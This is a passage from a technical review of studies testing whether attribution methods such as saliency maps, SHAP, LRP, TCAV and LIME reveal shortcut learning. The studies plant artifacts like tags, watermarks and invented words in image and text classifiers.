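But the normal networks' maps also resembled the ideal map, although those networks hardly responded to the tag. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal networks matched the ideal map slightly better (0.76) than those of spurious networks (0.71). An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it. The tag may be highlighted simply because it is visually prominent in the picture. *Feature salience* tests this possibility with watermarks on photographs of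 cats and dogs.

When the planted shortcut was a blurred background, the spurious networks' maps had a similarity of only 0.13–0.35 to the ideal map across the three datasets, even though the blur was in the image. But the ideal map marks the whole blurred background, and a network could recognize blur from a few edges, so a low score does not prove that a map is wrong. The figures are also hard to reconcile with another table in the paper's appendix, which appears to report the same comparison for blurred hand X-rays but gives similarities of 0.49–0.92, compared with 0.13–0.21 in the first table.

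### When the auditor has no tagged images

The comparison for unknown artifacts represents an engineer who has only images without the artifact. Adebayo and colleagues reason that if a network that relies on the artifact produces maps of these images that look just like a normal network's, nothing will alert her to the problem. They conclude that the attribution methods do not reveal an unknown tag or stripe.

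Their numbers support this conclusion only for guided backpropagation, whose similarities for the tag ranged from 0.64 to 0.75. For the other three methods, the similarities were between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak or barely above weak on the team's scale. With these methods, the spurious networks' maps therefore looked quite different from the normal networks', even without a tag in the picture. Taken at face value, this suggests that the maps might contain a warning sign of the shortcut.

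Whether attribution maps expose planted shortcuts depends on how much the maps of two normal networks differ. Networks trained from different random starting points can produce different maps without either being faulty. If two normal networks typically had a similarity of 0.8, a similarity of 0.37 between a normal network and a suspect one would suggest a problem, but it wouldn't if normal networks typically had 0.37 as well. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each kind, but none of their measures compares normal networks with each other.

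The conclusion may still be right, because the engineer has only one network and no normal counterpart to compare it with. She would have to notice a problem from a single set of maps, and two sets can differ without either looking suspicious by itself.

The similarity index is also a questionable measure of whether maps mark the right thing. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, applied the same three measures to artificial maps of simple shapes, some with a stripe. Maps that marked exactly the right places scored 1.00 for similarity to the ideal map, and maps of pure noise scored 0.97. In that setting, a high score is almost no evidence that a map is good, and the thresholds for weak and high similarity do not apply.

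### Concepts, training images and 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how a class's score responds when the network's internal representation shifts in the direction of a concept. The user defines the concept with example images. For the hand X-rays, the concepts included the planted artifacts and parts of the hand that radiologists examine, such as the wrist and finger joints.

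TCAV detected reliance on tags and stripes when the team tested for them, but it had difficulty detecting reliance on blur. When the team used only the anatomical concepts, a statistical test found no significant difference between the spurious and normal networks, so an engineer who had not thought of the tag would have had no warning. TCAV did not falsely detect reliance on the artifacts in normal networks. The team also tried using automatically generated image segments as concepts, so that users would not have to think of the tag, but the software isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

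Another approach ranks the training images by how much each one affects the network's loss on a test image. When the test image had the artifact, the spurious networks' top-ranked training images contained it more often. But more of these images also belonged to the test image's class, which usually counts as a sign of a good explanation. A user who looked only at the classes might therefore trust a spurious network more.

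Adebayo and colleagues conclude that this approach works only if the user picks a test image with the artifact. Bacha and George's sheep experiment is a partial exception, since a test photograph without a red square led them to training images that had one. But they started from a photograph that the network had misclassified, and they had planted the square themselves.

Finally, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. The team warned a randomly chosen group of participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

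| Explanation shown | Not warned, normal network | Not warned, spurious network | Warned, normal network | Warned, spurious network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV gave the spurious network a median rating below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, which is true if an effective explanation must make people reject the network. SmoothGrad maps did seem to raise some doubt without a warning, though not enough for rejection. People who saw these maps without a warning rated the spurious network one point lower than the normal one, while people who saw no explanations rated the two equally.

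In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), attribution maps clearly highlighted the planted backgrounds, but participants were unsure whether the network was reliable and did not reject it outright.

Ratings of this kind also depend on both whether people notice a shortcut and whether they mind it. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that people in their pilot studies considered a network fit for use even when they knew it was biased. A rating of 3 or 4 therefore does not show that someone missed the shortcut.

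### Forcing a network to use the artifact

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) argues that some earlier benchmarks were wrong about what a correct map should show. For example, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* used a network trained to tell dogs from birds in images whose backgrounds matched the class perfectly. Because the network did well on backgrounds alone, that paper assumed that a correct map should mark only the background.

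Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on the same data also did well on the animals alone, so a map that marks the dog might be correct. Cutting the dog out of the picture does not show whether the map is correct, because the network could recognize the dog-shaped hole.

Their solution, which they call label reassignment, is to make the original content of the image less informative. Before adding an artifact, they keep each image's label with probability r and switch it with probability 1 − r. A network that ignores the artifact then has an expected accuracy of at most

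max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the new labels are random, so no feature of the original image helps predict them. Zhou and colleagues then add the artifact to every image whose new label is positive. A network that classifies more than 95% of a reasonably large test set correctly must be using the artifact.

They applied this to photographs of easily confused bird species, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. The artifacts were blur around the edges of the picture, a darkened center, a stripe of shifted colors, a stripe of noise, and a watermark with the letters "IMG" and four digits. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 were over 95% accurate. For these, they computed the share of total absolute attribution that fell within the region the artifact could alter, which they expected to be close to 100%.

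None of the five methods came consistently close. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. A map of random scores would have put 40% there. The average pixel inside the region therefore received about 3.3 times as much attribution as the average pixel outside. That might be enough to draw attention to a watermark, but nearly a third of the attribution still went to parts of the image unrelated to the label.

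Some of that remaining attribution could be correct. The center of a photograph may be dark because someone darkened it or because the bird was photographed at dusk. The surrounding pixels help distinguish the two cases, even though they are unrelated to the label by themselves. A network that compared the center with its surroundings would depend on both, and a faithful map would show this. The objection applies less to a watermark, which a network can recognize without using the rest of the picture.

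Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the maps followed changes in the network's reliance on the artifact. As a network's accuracy rises during training, it must be using the artifact more, so the share of attribution on the artifact should rise too. That share rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. For most other combinations of method and artifact, the trend was slight or noisy.

The same combination was the only one in which the share rose consistently as the artifact became easier to see. This strength is of limited use, because auditors least need a map when the artifact is already obvious.

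In another experiment, they varied r from 0.5 to 1, so that the birds themselves became informative again. Suppose the network is perfect, and treat the artifact and the rest of the image as two players whose payoff is accuracy. Accuracy is 0.5 with neither, 1 with the artifact or with both, and at most r with the rest alone. Averaged over the two orders, the artifact adds at least (0.5 + 1 − r)/2 of a total gain of 0.5, so its share of the credit is

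share of the artifact ≥ 1.5 − r

With r = 0.8, the artifact should get at least 70% of the attribution. The share that SHAP gave to watermarks fell as r rose, as expected. The shares it gave to the other artifacts did not follow this pattern, although SHAP approximates Shapley values (for the output on one image rather than for accuracy).

Because a network can also base its answer on a missing artifact, Zhou and colleagues counted attribution anywhere the artifact could have been, even in images without one. The maps were often better at marking a watermark than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network may look for a watermark and default to "negative" when it finds none, in which case a map would have no particular place to mark.

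### Images in which the artifact decides the answer

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner reached a more favorable conclusion in *Right for the Wrong Reason* (2023). They trained networks to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays after adding an artifact to between 0% and 100% of the positive training images. The artifacts imitated faults in real X-rays: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image.

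The study tested five attribution methods, including SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, on an ordinary network. It also tested Attri-Net, a classifier that produces a map for each disease, then predicts the disease from that map with a simple logistic regression. Attri-Net's maps are therefore part of the calculation rather than explanations added afterward.

Sun and colleagues mainly measured what share of the artifact's pixels ranked in the image's top 10% by attribution. SHAP did extremely well on tags but poorly on the bright lines. They explain that SHAP scored whole patches of the image, and a small tag is more likely than a long line to fit inside one patch. Attri-Net had the most balanced results and was the only method that marked the lines in a way people could interpret. Sun and colleagues conclude that both SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for finding reliance on spurious signals.

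Guided backpropagation marked the artifacts about equally often whether or not the training data contained them. This agrees with Adebayo and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation was the most prone to false alarms, although it also matched the ideal map best when the network relied on the tag.

Sun and colleagues got good results partly because they scored a map only if adding the artifact reversed the network's answer. This rule ensures that the network relied on the artifact for that image, but it also selects the easiest cases. In the two-feature hospital model, it would keep the healthy patient with a tag, for whom every method reveals the shortcut, and leave out the patient with both the disease and the tag, for whom some methods miss it. An auditor who didn't know about the tag could not select images this way.

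Sun and colleagues' measure also doesn't penalize attribution outside the artifact, so a map can get the maximum score for a small tag while highlighting large areas of the lungs. They chose this deliberately, because the network might be using those areas too.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) uses a stricter measure and gets different results. It tests classifiers that receive both an image and a text, with a hospital token planted in chest X-rays. It scores each method by dividing the area shared by the marked region and the token by the total area they cover. The best ordinary input-level method it compares reached only 0.15, while the paper's own method, which searches for edits that change the prediction, reached 0.84.

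That method also flagged every case in which the network followed the planted token, with no false alarms. It did so by detecting that the network had switched from relying mostly on the text to relying mostly on the image. Each group had at most ten X-ray cases, so the true detection and false-alarm rates could be considerably worse.

### Patterns that a computer can find in a map

Cardozo and colleagues tested whether maps contain information about a shortcut even when people can't see it. For each artifact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, all on simple images of shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell the two groups apart, using maps from 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on maps from the remaining 60 networks. They call this classifier's accuracy the Explainer Divergence Score. Guessing would score 50%.

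The table shows Integrated Gradients scores on two datasets of shapes. The hardest maps come from images that neither contain the artifact nor belong to the class associated with it.

| Planted artifact | dSprites, all images | dSprites, hardest images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Vertical stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
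| Noise on every pixel | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier recognized spurious networks almost perfectly from maps of images unrelated to the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues report that these maps show no obvious sign a person could use, but this is their own judgment, which they did not test with participants. The classifier scored high even when the shortcut was noise, which is diffuse and has no location for a map to mark.

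Rankings of training images also contained information about the shortcut, with scores of 80–89% on dSprites and 68–87% on 3dshapes. A concept-based method did worse, at 57–74% across both datasets.

These results support the suspicion that the weak similarities in Adebayo and colleagues' test reflected a real effect. Planting a shortcut seems to change how a network processes images in general, and the change can appear in attribution maps even when the image lacks the artifact.

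The experiment only partly tested the claim in the paper's subtitle, that some explanations may be effective for detecting *unknown* spurious correlations. The person inspecting the maps would not need to know the artifact, but the classifier learned from 70 networks that relied on it. To build such a classifier for a hospital's X-ray network, an auditor would have to train dozens of networks with the suspected shortcut and dozens without it. An auditor who can do that already has a trait in mind and could test the hospital's network for it directly. The method would be much more useful if a classifier trained on squares and stripes could also recognize networks that relied on noise.

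*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* reads attribution maps by running statistical tests on groups of three networks, so it also needs something to compare the suspect network with. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides images into meaningful segments and tabulates the average attribution of each. Its tables revealed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images, which an auditor looking at a few maps could miss. But a table can show a shortcut only if the segmentation separates it from the rest of the image.

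### Why the studies reach different conclusions

In Adebayo and colleagues' test for unknown artifacts, the engineer has not thought of the tag and none of her images contains one, but these two conditions need not occur together. If a fifth of her images had tags, she would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one by viewing the maps for ten randomly chosen images. If only 1% had tags, the chance would be about 10%. Knowing about an artifact in advance helps partly because the auditor then knows which images to inspect. When the artifact is common in the images, a person may find it without a hint.

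The husky and wolf task is the clearest case, because every photograph has a background. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated it with comparison groups that the original experiment lacked. Participants studied photographs with the network's answers, and some also saw attribution maps. They then predicted the network's answers for new photographs without maps. By the last of three sessions, people who had never seen maps were right 63% of the time, compared with 84% for those who had studied Grad-CAM maps and 78% for those who had studied SmoothGrad maps. A control group that saw maps unrelated to the network did no better than people without maps (61%).

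This is good evidence that maps can teach people about a shortcut nobody has pointed out to them. But the benefit depended on the task. When Colin and colleagues used everyday photographs, half of which the network had misclassified, participants with maps were right 54–63% of the time in the last session, compared with 59% for those without. Their analysis suggests that maps help less when it is hard to tell *what* in the marked region drives the decision.

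Color and shape create this difficulty because they occupy the same pixels. Sixt and colleagues planted both as biases in pictures of two kinds of imaginary animal. They did not test attribution maps, but one group of participants saw concept-based explanations that highlighted regions of the picture. One participant complained that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Only 32% of this group recognized that color mattered, compared with 59% of a group that saw only pictures sorted by the network's output and 82% of a group that saw the same animal gradually altered until the network's answer changed.

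Blur presents the same difficulty and is also hard to see, which is why Adebayo and colleagues' maps and many of Zhou and colleagues' reveal it poorly. Cardozo and colleagues' success with noise is consistent with this, because their classifier could learn which patterns in a map accompanied noise without having to recognize the noise itself. It learned them from examples that an auditor would rarely have.

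Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before an audit, developers train networks that are certain to rely on a known artifact and check whether their explanation method reveals it. This test estimates how often the method misses that artifact, but not how often it misses others. On Sun and colleagues' chest X-rays, SHAP would have passed the test with hospital tags and then done poorly on bright lines in the same images.

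## When a map highlights an artifact, has the model learned to use it?

The best-known shortcut that an attribution map has exposed is a photographer's tag on pictures of horses. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, found it while comparing a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. The Fisher vector classifier, an older design, summarizes an image's local textures as a long list of statistics and applies a linear rule to them. The two recognized horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision measures how consistently a classifier ranks pictures with horses above pictures without them.

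The network's layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) map marked the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's map marked the bottom left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse photographs had such a tag, which had apparently gone unnoticed through years of use.

The map led the researchers to the tag, but editing the photographs showed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) reports that the classifier missed a horse after the researchers erased the tag, and classified a sports car as a horse after they pasted the tag onto its picture. The network's output hardly changed when they removed the tag.

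### Sorting maps into groups

Looking at maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a way to sort them, called spectral relevance analysis. They compute an LRP map for every photograph of a class, shrink the maps to 20 by 20 cells and link each map to the ones most similar to it. The links go into a matrix

L = D − W

where W records which maps are linked and D records how many links each map has. If the maps fall into completely separate groups, the number of groups equals the number of eigenvalues of L that are 0. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the researchers look for several eigenvalues close to 0 followed by a jump. A person then examines examples from each group.

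The method found four groups of maps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse images. One group marked a horse and rider, and another marked hurdles and other riding equipment. The remaining two marked the tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide photographs.

The method also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected the maps by hand. One group of the network's airplane maps highlighted the edges of the picture, where software had added padding to make the photographs square. Around airplanes, this padding was usually plain blue. When the researchers changed how they padded the images, the network's output changed considerably. Padding is a software setting that an auditor would be unlikely to suspect, like the resizing routine in Kauffmann and colleagues' defect detector.

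Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that explanations let people judge whether a model's strategy is valid, which test scores alone do not. The tag and the padding are good evidence that maps can lead people to real shortcuts. But maps also highlight artifacts that turn out to be harmless, and those cases don't become the subject of famous papers. In the 2022 study of planted artifacts, for example, maps from normal networks also marked the tags on X-rays.

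### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested how much a map depends on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and checked whether the map changed. In a separate test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

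The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps stayed nearly the same however many layers the team randomized. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. A small bird remained visible in its map after the team randomized several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores changed so much that the correlation between signed maps fell to about 0 almost at once.

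The bird stays visible for the same reason the brightness classifier's map looked like the photograph. In a linear model with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's brightness by its weight, so even random weights produce a noisy copy of the photograph. The gradient map for those weights is pure noise. If a tag has a brightness of 0.9 and its surroundings a brightness of 0.3, the tag's pixels will have absolute scores three times as large on average, although the model has learned nothing about tags.

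Edges can also appear in a map because even a random filter in a simple convolutional network can produce an outline. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern is constant across a uniform area but changes at an edge. Adebayo and colleagues found that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no model or training data.

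Later studies have qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to randomized weights, and that the outcome depends on the randomization method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also depends on the images. If a photograph contains only a bird, the maps of a trained and a random network may both mark the bird, and the trained network's map may still be right. The paper therefore tested pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, where only one of them determined the label. The maps then marked the correct object and differed from a random network's maps. Guided backpropagation passed this test, as did the plain gradient.

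Researchers can also design a method to pass the randomization test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents one whose map goes almost blank when any layer is randomized. But passing does not make a map correct, since a method that drew fresh random noise for every network would pass too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reads too much into the test when it takes low similarity between maps before and after randomization to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Randomizing the weights removes everything a network has learned, so it does not show whether a map would change if the network had learned one more or one fewer shortcut.

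### A watermark on cats and dogs

*Feature salience*, a 2026 paper by Benedict Clark and three colleagues, tests this. The team made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it predicted the label. In the second, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats, and the third had no watermarks. The team trained 25 networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points, and tested each network on all three versions. The table gives the AUC.

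| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row relied on a shortcut. They did best while the watermark predicted the label and lost a lot of accuracy when it no longer did. The networks in the second row performed almost equally well everywhere.

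If attribution maps show what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out much more in the maps of the first group than in those of the second. To check, the team made two copies of every test photograph, one with a watermark and one without, and computed

relative importance = (average absolute score on the watermark's pixels) / (average absolute score on all pixels)

The table gives the values for watermarked photographs, averaged over cats and dogs. A value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels scored twice as high as the average pixel. Deconvolution is related to guided backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP is a fast approximation to SHAP. LRP-ε and LRP-αβ are two versions of LRP, and LRP-αβ passes positive and negative contributions back separately.

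| Method | Trained with watermarks mostly on dogs | Trained with watermarks on half of each | Trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.85 | 1.68 | 2.38 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.32 |
| LRP-ε | 1.91 | 1.71 | 2.25 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.03 | 1.70 | 3.03 |
| Edge filter (no network) | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |

The maps highlighted the watermark in every case, most strongly for networks trained without it. In images without a watermark, the same pixels nearly always scored between 1.0 and 1.2. Watermarks in random positions gave similar results.

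Across all three groups of networks, the presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method. For the edge filter, which does not involve a network, it explained 39%. In a comparison of the networks that had learned the shortcut with those trained with watermarks on half of each class, the training data explained only 2% to 3% of the variation. Clark's team concludes that maps mainly reflect how visually prominent something is in the picture.

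The team also looked for the pattern that accounted for the most variation among the maps of watermarked photographs. The watermark was clearly visible in that pattern for every method and every kind of training, so the paper warns against building other tools on attribution maps without checking them again. This could affect methods that group maps, although in the horse study the neural network's maps did not form a separate group for tagged photographs.

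### The same picture with reversed numbers

Software normally codes black as 0 and white as 1. The team repeated the experiment with this code reversed. The pictures were the same, and the new networks were about as accurate and learned the same shortcut. For networks that had learned it, however, Gradient SHAP, LRP-ε and Integrated Gradients now assigned less attribution to the watermark's pixels when the watermark was present than when it was absent. An auditor using these methods could easily have missed the shortcut. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still assigned more attribution to those pixels when the watermark was present, which suggests that these two methods respond more to edges than to the pixel values themselves.

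This fits the earlier bright-tag example. With the code reversed, the tag has a value of 0.1 and its surroundings 0.7, so with random weights the tag's average absolute score is one seventh that of its surroundings instead of three times it. Reversing the code also changes an all-zero baseline from black to white, and a pale watermark differs little from white.

In another experiment, the trait was the lightness of the whole picture. The team used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. This gave lightness its own input features, which it lacks in an ordinary color image. In one version of the dataset, they darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. Networks trained on this version had an AUC of 0.97 on similar images, but only 0.64 when dark and bright pictures were equally common in both classes.

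Despite this strong reliance, four of the five methods gave lightness more attribution in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whatever the network had learned. The gap was somewhat wider for networks that had learned the shortcut, especially with LRP-αβ. The fifth method, Deconvolution, behaved as a useful method should. It gave lightness slightly more attribution in both dark and bright pictures, and only for the networks that relied on lightness.

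### Using a feature that does not predict the label

A watermark that is equally common on cats and dogs can also be useful to a network. If the watermark covers part of an animal, the network may need to detect it to subtract its effect.

A case with two features shows how this works. Let z be 1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one, and let d be the exposure of the X-ray, which varies from image to image and has nothing to do with the disease. The brightness of the bone depends on both, while the brightness of the background depends only on the exposure:

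x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

Suppose d is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Diagnosing patients by the sign of x₁ is correct 69% of the time, and using x₂ alone is no better than chance. But x₁ − x₂ equals z, so a model that subtracts the background from the bone is always right. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because the ideal model uses it to remove noise from a predictive feature, even though x₂ does not predict the label on its own.

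For a sick patient with an exposure of 2, the inputs are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives the bone a score of 3 and the background −2. The model does not rely on exposure, the irrelevant latent trait, because raising exposure by 1 raises both features by 1 and leaves the output the same. An auditor might still take the background's score as a sign of a shortcut. A worse model that outputs x₁ alone does rely on exposure, because its output changes whenever exposure does. Yet it gets scores of 3 for the bone and 0 for the background, which don't suggest a shortcut.

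Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, studied a general version of this problem, in which the noise in x₁ has standard deviation s₁, the noise in x₂ has standard deviation s₂, and the correlation between them is c. The weights of the best classifier satisfy

w₂ = −(c·s₁/s₂)·w₁

so it ignores x₂ only if the noise in the two features is uncorrelated. They propose that an explanation should call a feature important only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. Researchers now call this the statistical association property. The gradient lacks it, and so do methods that measure how much accuracy falls when someone removes or shuffles a feature.

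According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), the answer for Shapley values may depend on how one fills in the unknown features. In the X-ray example, both versions described earlier give x₂ a nonzero score. Treating the features as independent gives −2, and averaging over patients who share the known values gives about 0.18.

An alternative called the pattern method does give a suppressor a score of 0. It scores each feature in a linear model by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, the output is z, which is unrelated to d, so the covariance is 0 for the background and 1 for the bone.

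Whether this is an improvement depends on what the user wants to know. If another hospital crops its X-rays so that x₂ is always 0, the ideal model's accuracy falls from 100% to 69%. Someone who wants to know what could make the model fail needs to know that it uses x₂, and a score of 0 would hide that. Someone looking for shortcuts also needs to know whether x₂ predicts the label, which they can check in the training data without using the model.

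| | Feature predicts the label | Feature does not predict the label |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses the feature | Valid signal or shortcut | Suppressor, or an accident of training |
| Model does not use the feature | Correlation that the model has not exploited | Irrelevant feature |

An attribution method without the statistical association property cannot distinguish the two cases in the top row. In the simulations in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), various methods attributed importance to suppressors. According to the paper, it is hard to estimate how much this matters in practice.

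### How strong is the evidence that prominence drives the maps?

The cat and dog experiment measures whether maps distinguish a watermark that predicted the label from one that did not, rather than whether maps show reliance. The networks trained without watermarks did worse when watermarks appeared, and worst when most of them were on dogs, which suggests the unfamiliar watermark pushed their answers toward "cat". Their maps may therefore have correctly shown that the watermark affected the output, even though the networks had never learned to use it. Clark's team did not measure how much adding a watermark to a photograph changed the output, so the experiment cannot show how closely attribution followed reliance.

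Taking absolute values also hides whether pixels' contributions add up or cancel. Suppose a watermark has two pixels, which score +0.3 and +0.3 in one network and +0.3 and −0.3 in another. The average absolute score is 0.3 in both, but the watermark adds 0.6 to the first network's output and nothing to the second's. A network that uses the watermark as a shortcut should look more like the first. Randomizing a network's weights disrupted the signs far more than the absolute scores, so signed scores might have separated the groups better.

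The figure of 2% to 3% understates the difference between the groups because it is a share of the variation across photographs with and without watermarks, and most of that variation comes from the watermark itself. The published averages and standard errors imply that, among watermarked photographs alone, the training data explained roughly 11% of the variation for Integrated Gradients and 20% for LRP-αβ. Someone who used one photograph's score to guess whether a network had learned the shortcut or had trained with watermarks on half of each class would be right about 64% of the time with Integrated Gradients and 69% with LRP-αβ. One score is therefore weak evidence, and these accuracies are probably too high because each score is an average over five networks.

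All five methods scored the watermark higher when it had predicted the label, so the maps contained some information about the shortcut. But an auditor who treated a high score as a warning would have been most suspicious of the networks trained without watermarks.

The team tested only small networks with three convolutional layers and left the attribution methods at their default settings. They did not test the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, the two methods that passed the 2018 sanity checks most clearly. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024), an earlier benchmark, covered three network architectures and found that popular methods often did no better than random scores or edge detectors, which makes it less likely that the 2026 result is specific to one small network. There seems to be no published reply to the 2026 paper yet.

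The 2026 experiment also did not repeat the original horse study. *Feature salience* describes its LRP settings as the ones that had led to the watermark's discovery, but the 2019 paper used the αβ rule for its neural network, and the resulting maps did not highlight the watermark. The maps that did highlight it came from the Fisher vector classifier and used a different set of rules. The conclusion that this classifier relied on the watermark does not depend on the maps, because the classifier missed the horse when the watermark was erased.

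## How well do attributions find shortcuts in text classifiers?

Highlighted words are easier to interpret than highlighted patches of an image, because a word already has a meaning, whereas a patch might matter for its color, texture or edges. But a word can also matter to a classifier because of its position or because it appears in another sentence too, and the highlight looks the same in each case.

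Several well-known textual shortcuts come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Kind of shortcut | Example | What highlighted words can show |
|---|---|---|
| One word | "Never" in the second sentence, taken as a sign of contradiction | The word |
| Several words together | "3 out of 10" in a film review | The words, but not that they count only in combination |
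| Word order | The label depends on which of two words comes first | Both words, but not the rule about order |
| Overlap | Shared words, taken as a sign that one sentence implies the other | The shared words, which a sound model also needs |
| Length | A long second sentence, taken as a sign of neither implication nor contradiction | Every word a little |
| Style or topic | Formal writing, taken as a sign of a positive review | Scattered words that the reader has to recognize as a pattern |

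"The doctor paid the lawyer" and "The lawyer paid the doctor" contain the same words, so a model that counts shared words would predict that the first implies the second. Highlights on "doctor", "paid" and "lawyer" could come from that model or from one that identifies who paid whom. The maps that marked the optic disc in glaucoma photographs were ambiguous in the same way.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) doubt that a person could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted texts. They therefore tested only shortcuts made of particular words.

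### Invented words in film reviews

The team used three collections of English text, each with two labels: sentences from film reviews (about 20 words each), full IMDB reviews (about ten times as long), and Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. They copied some of the texts, inserted invented words at random positions in the copies, and set each copy's label by a rule about those words, regardless of the original text. Under the simplest rule, the label depended on which of two invented words was present. Under the context rule, that word counted only if a third invented word was also present. Under the order rule, the first two invented words were both present, and the label depended on which came first.

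They trained an LSTM and BERT on the mixture of ordinary and altered texts. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, and BERT is a larger network that Google had already trained on general text.

The team checked that the models had learned the shortcuts by testing them only on altered texts. Every model classified at least 99.7% of these correctly, while models trained only on the original data got 50%. As with Zhou and colleagues' label reassignment, this shows that the successful models used the invented words.

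For the two-word rules, the accuracy test cannot show that a model uses both words. Every altered text contains both, so a model that ignored the context word would also score 100%, as would one that used only the first word of an ordered pair. The team discouraged such models by scattering single invented words through ordinary training texts, but some may still have learned to use one word. An attribution method that ranks only one of the two words highly may therefore sometimes be right about the model.

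The table gives each method's precision on the IMDB reviews, which is the share of top-ranked words that are invented. We count the top word for the one-word rule and the top two for the other rules. A random ranking scores at most 0.01.

| Method | BERT: one word | BERT: context | BERT: order | LSTM: one word | LSTM: context | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
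| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder-word baseline | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Most methods found single words almost perfectly in at least one of the models, but that success did not carry over to pairs. Precision also doesn't show how far down the ranking the second word can fall. Bastings and colleagues measured how far a reader must go to find every invented word. For BERT and the context rule, the average was 2 words with the length of the gradient, 97 with LIME and 109 with Integrated Gradients and a placeholder baseline. LIME had a precision of 0.77, but few readers would check 97 highlighted words in a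 film review.

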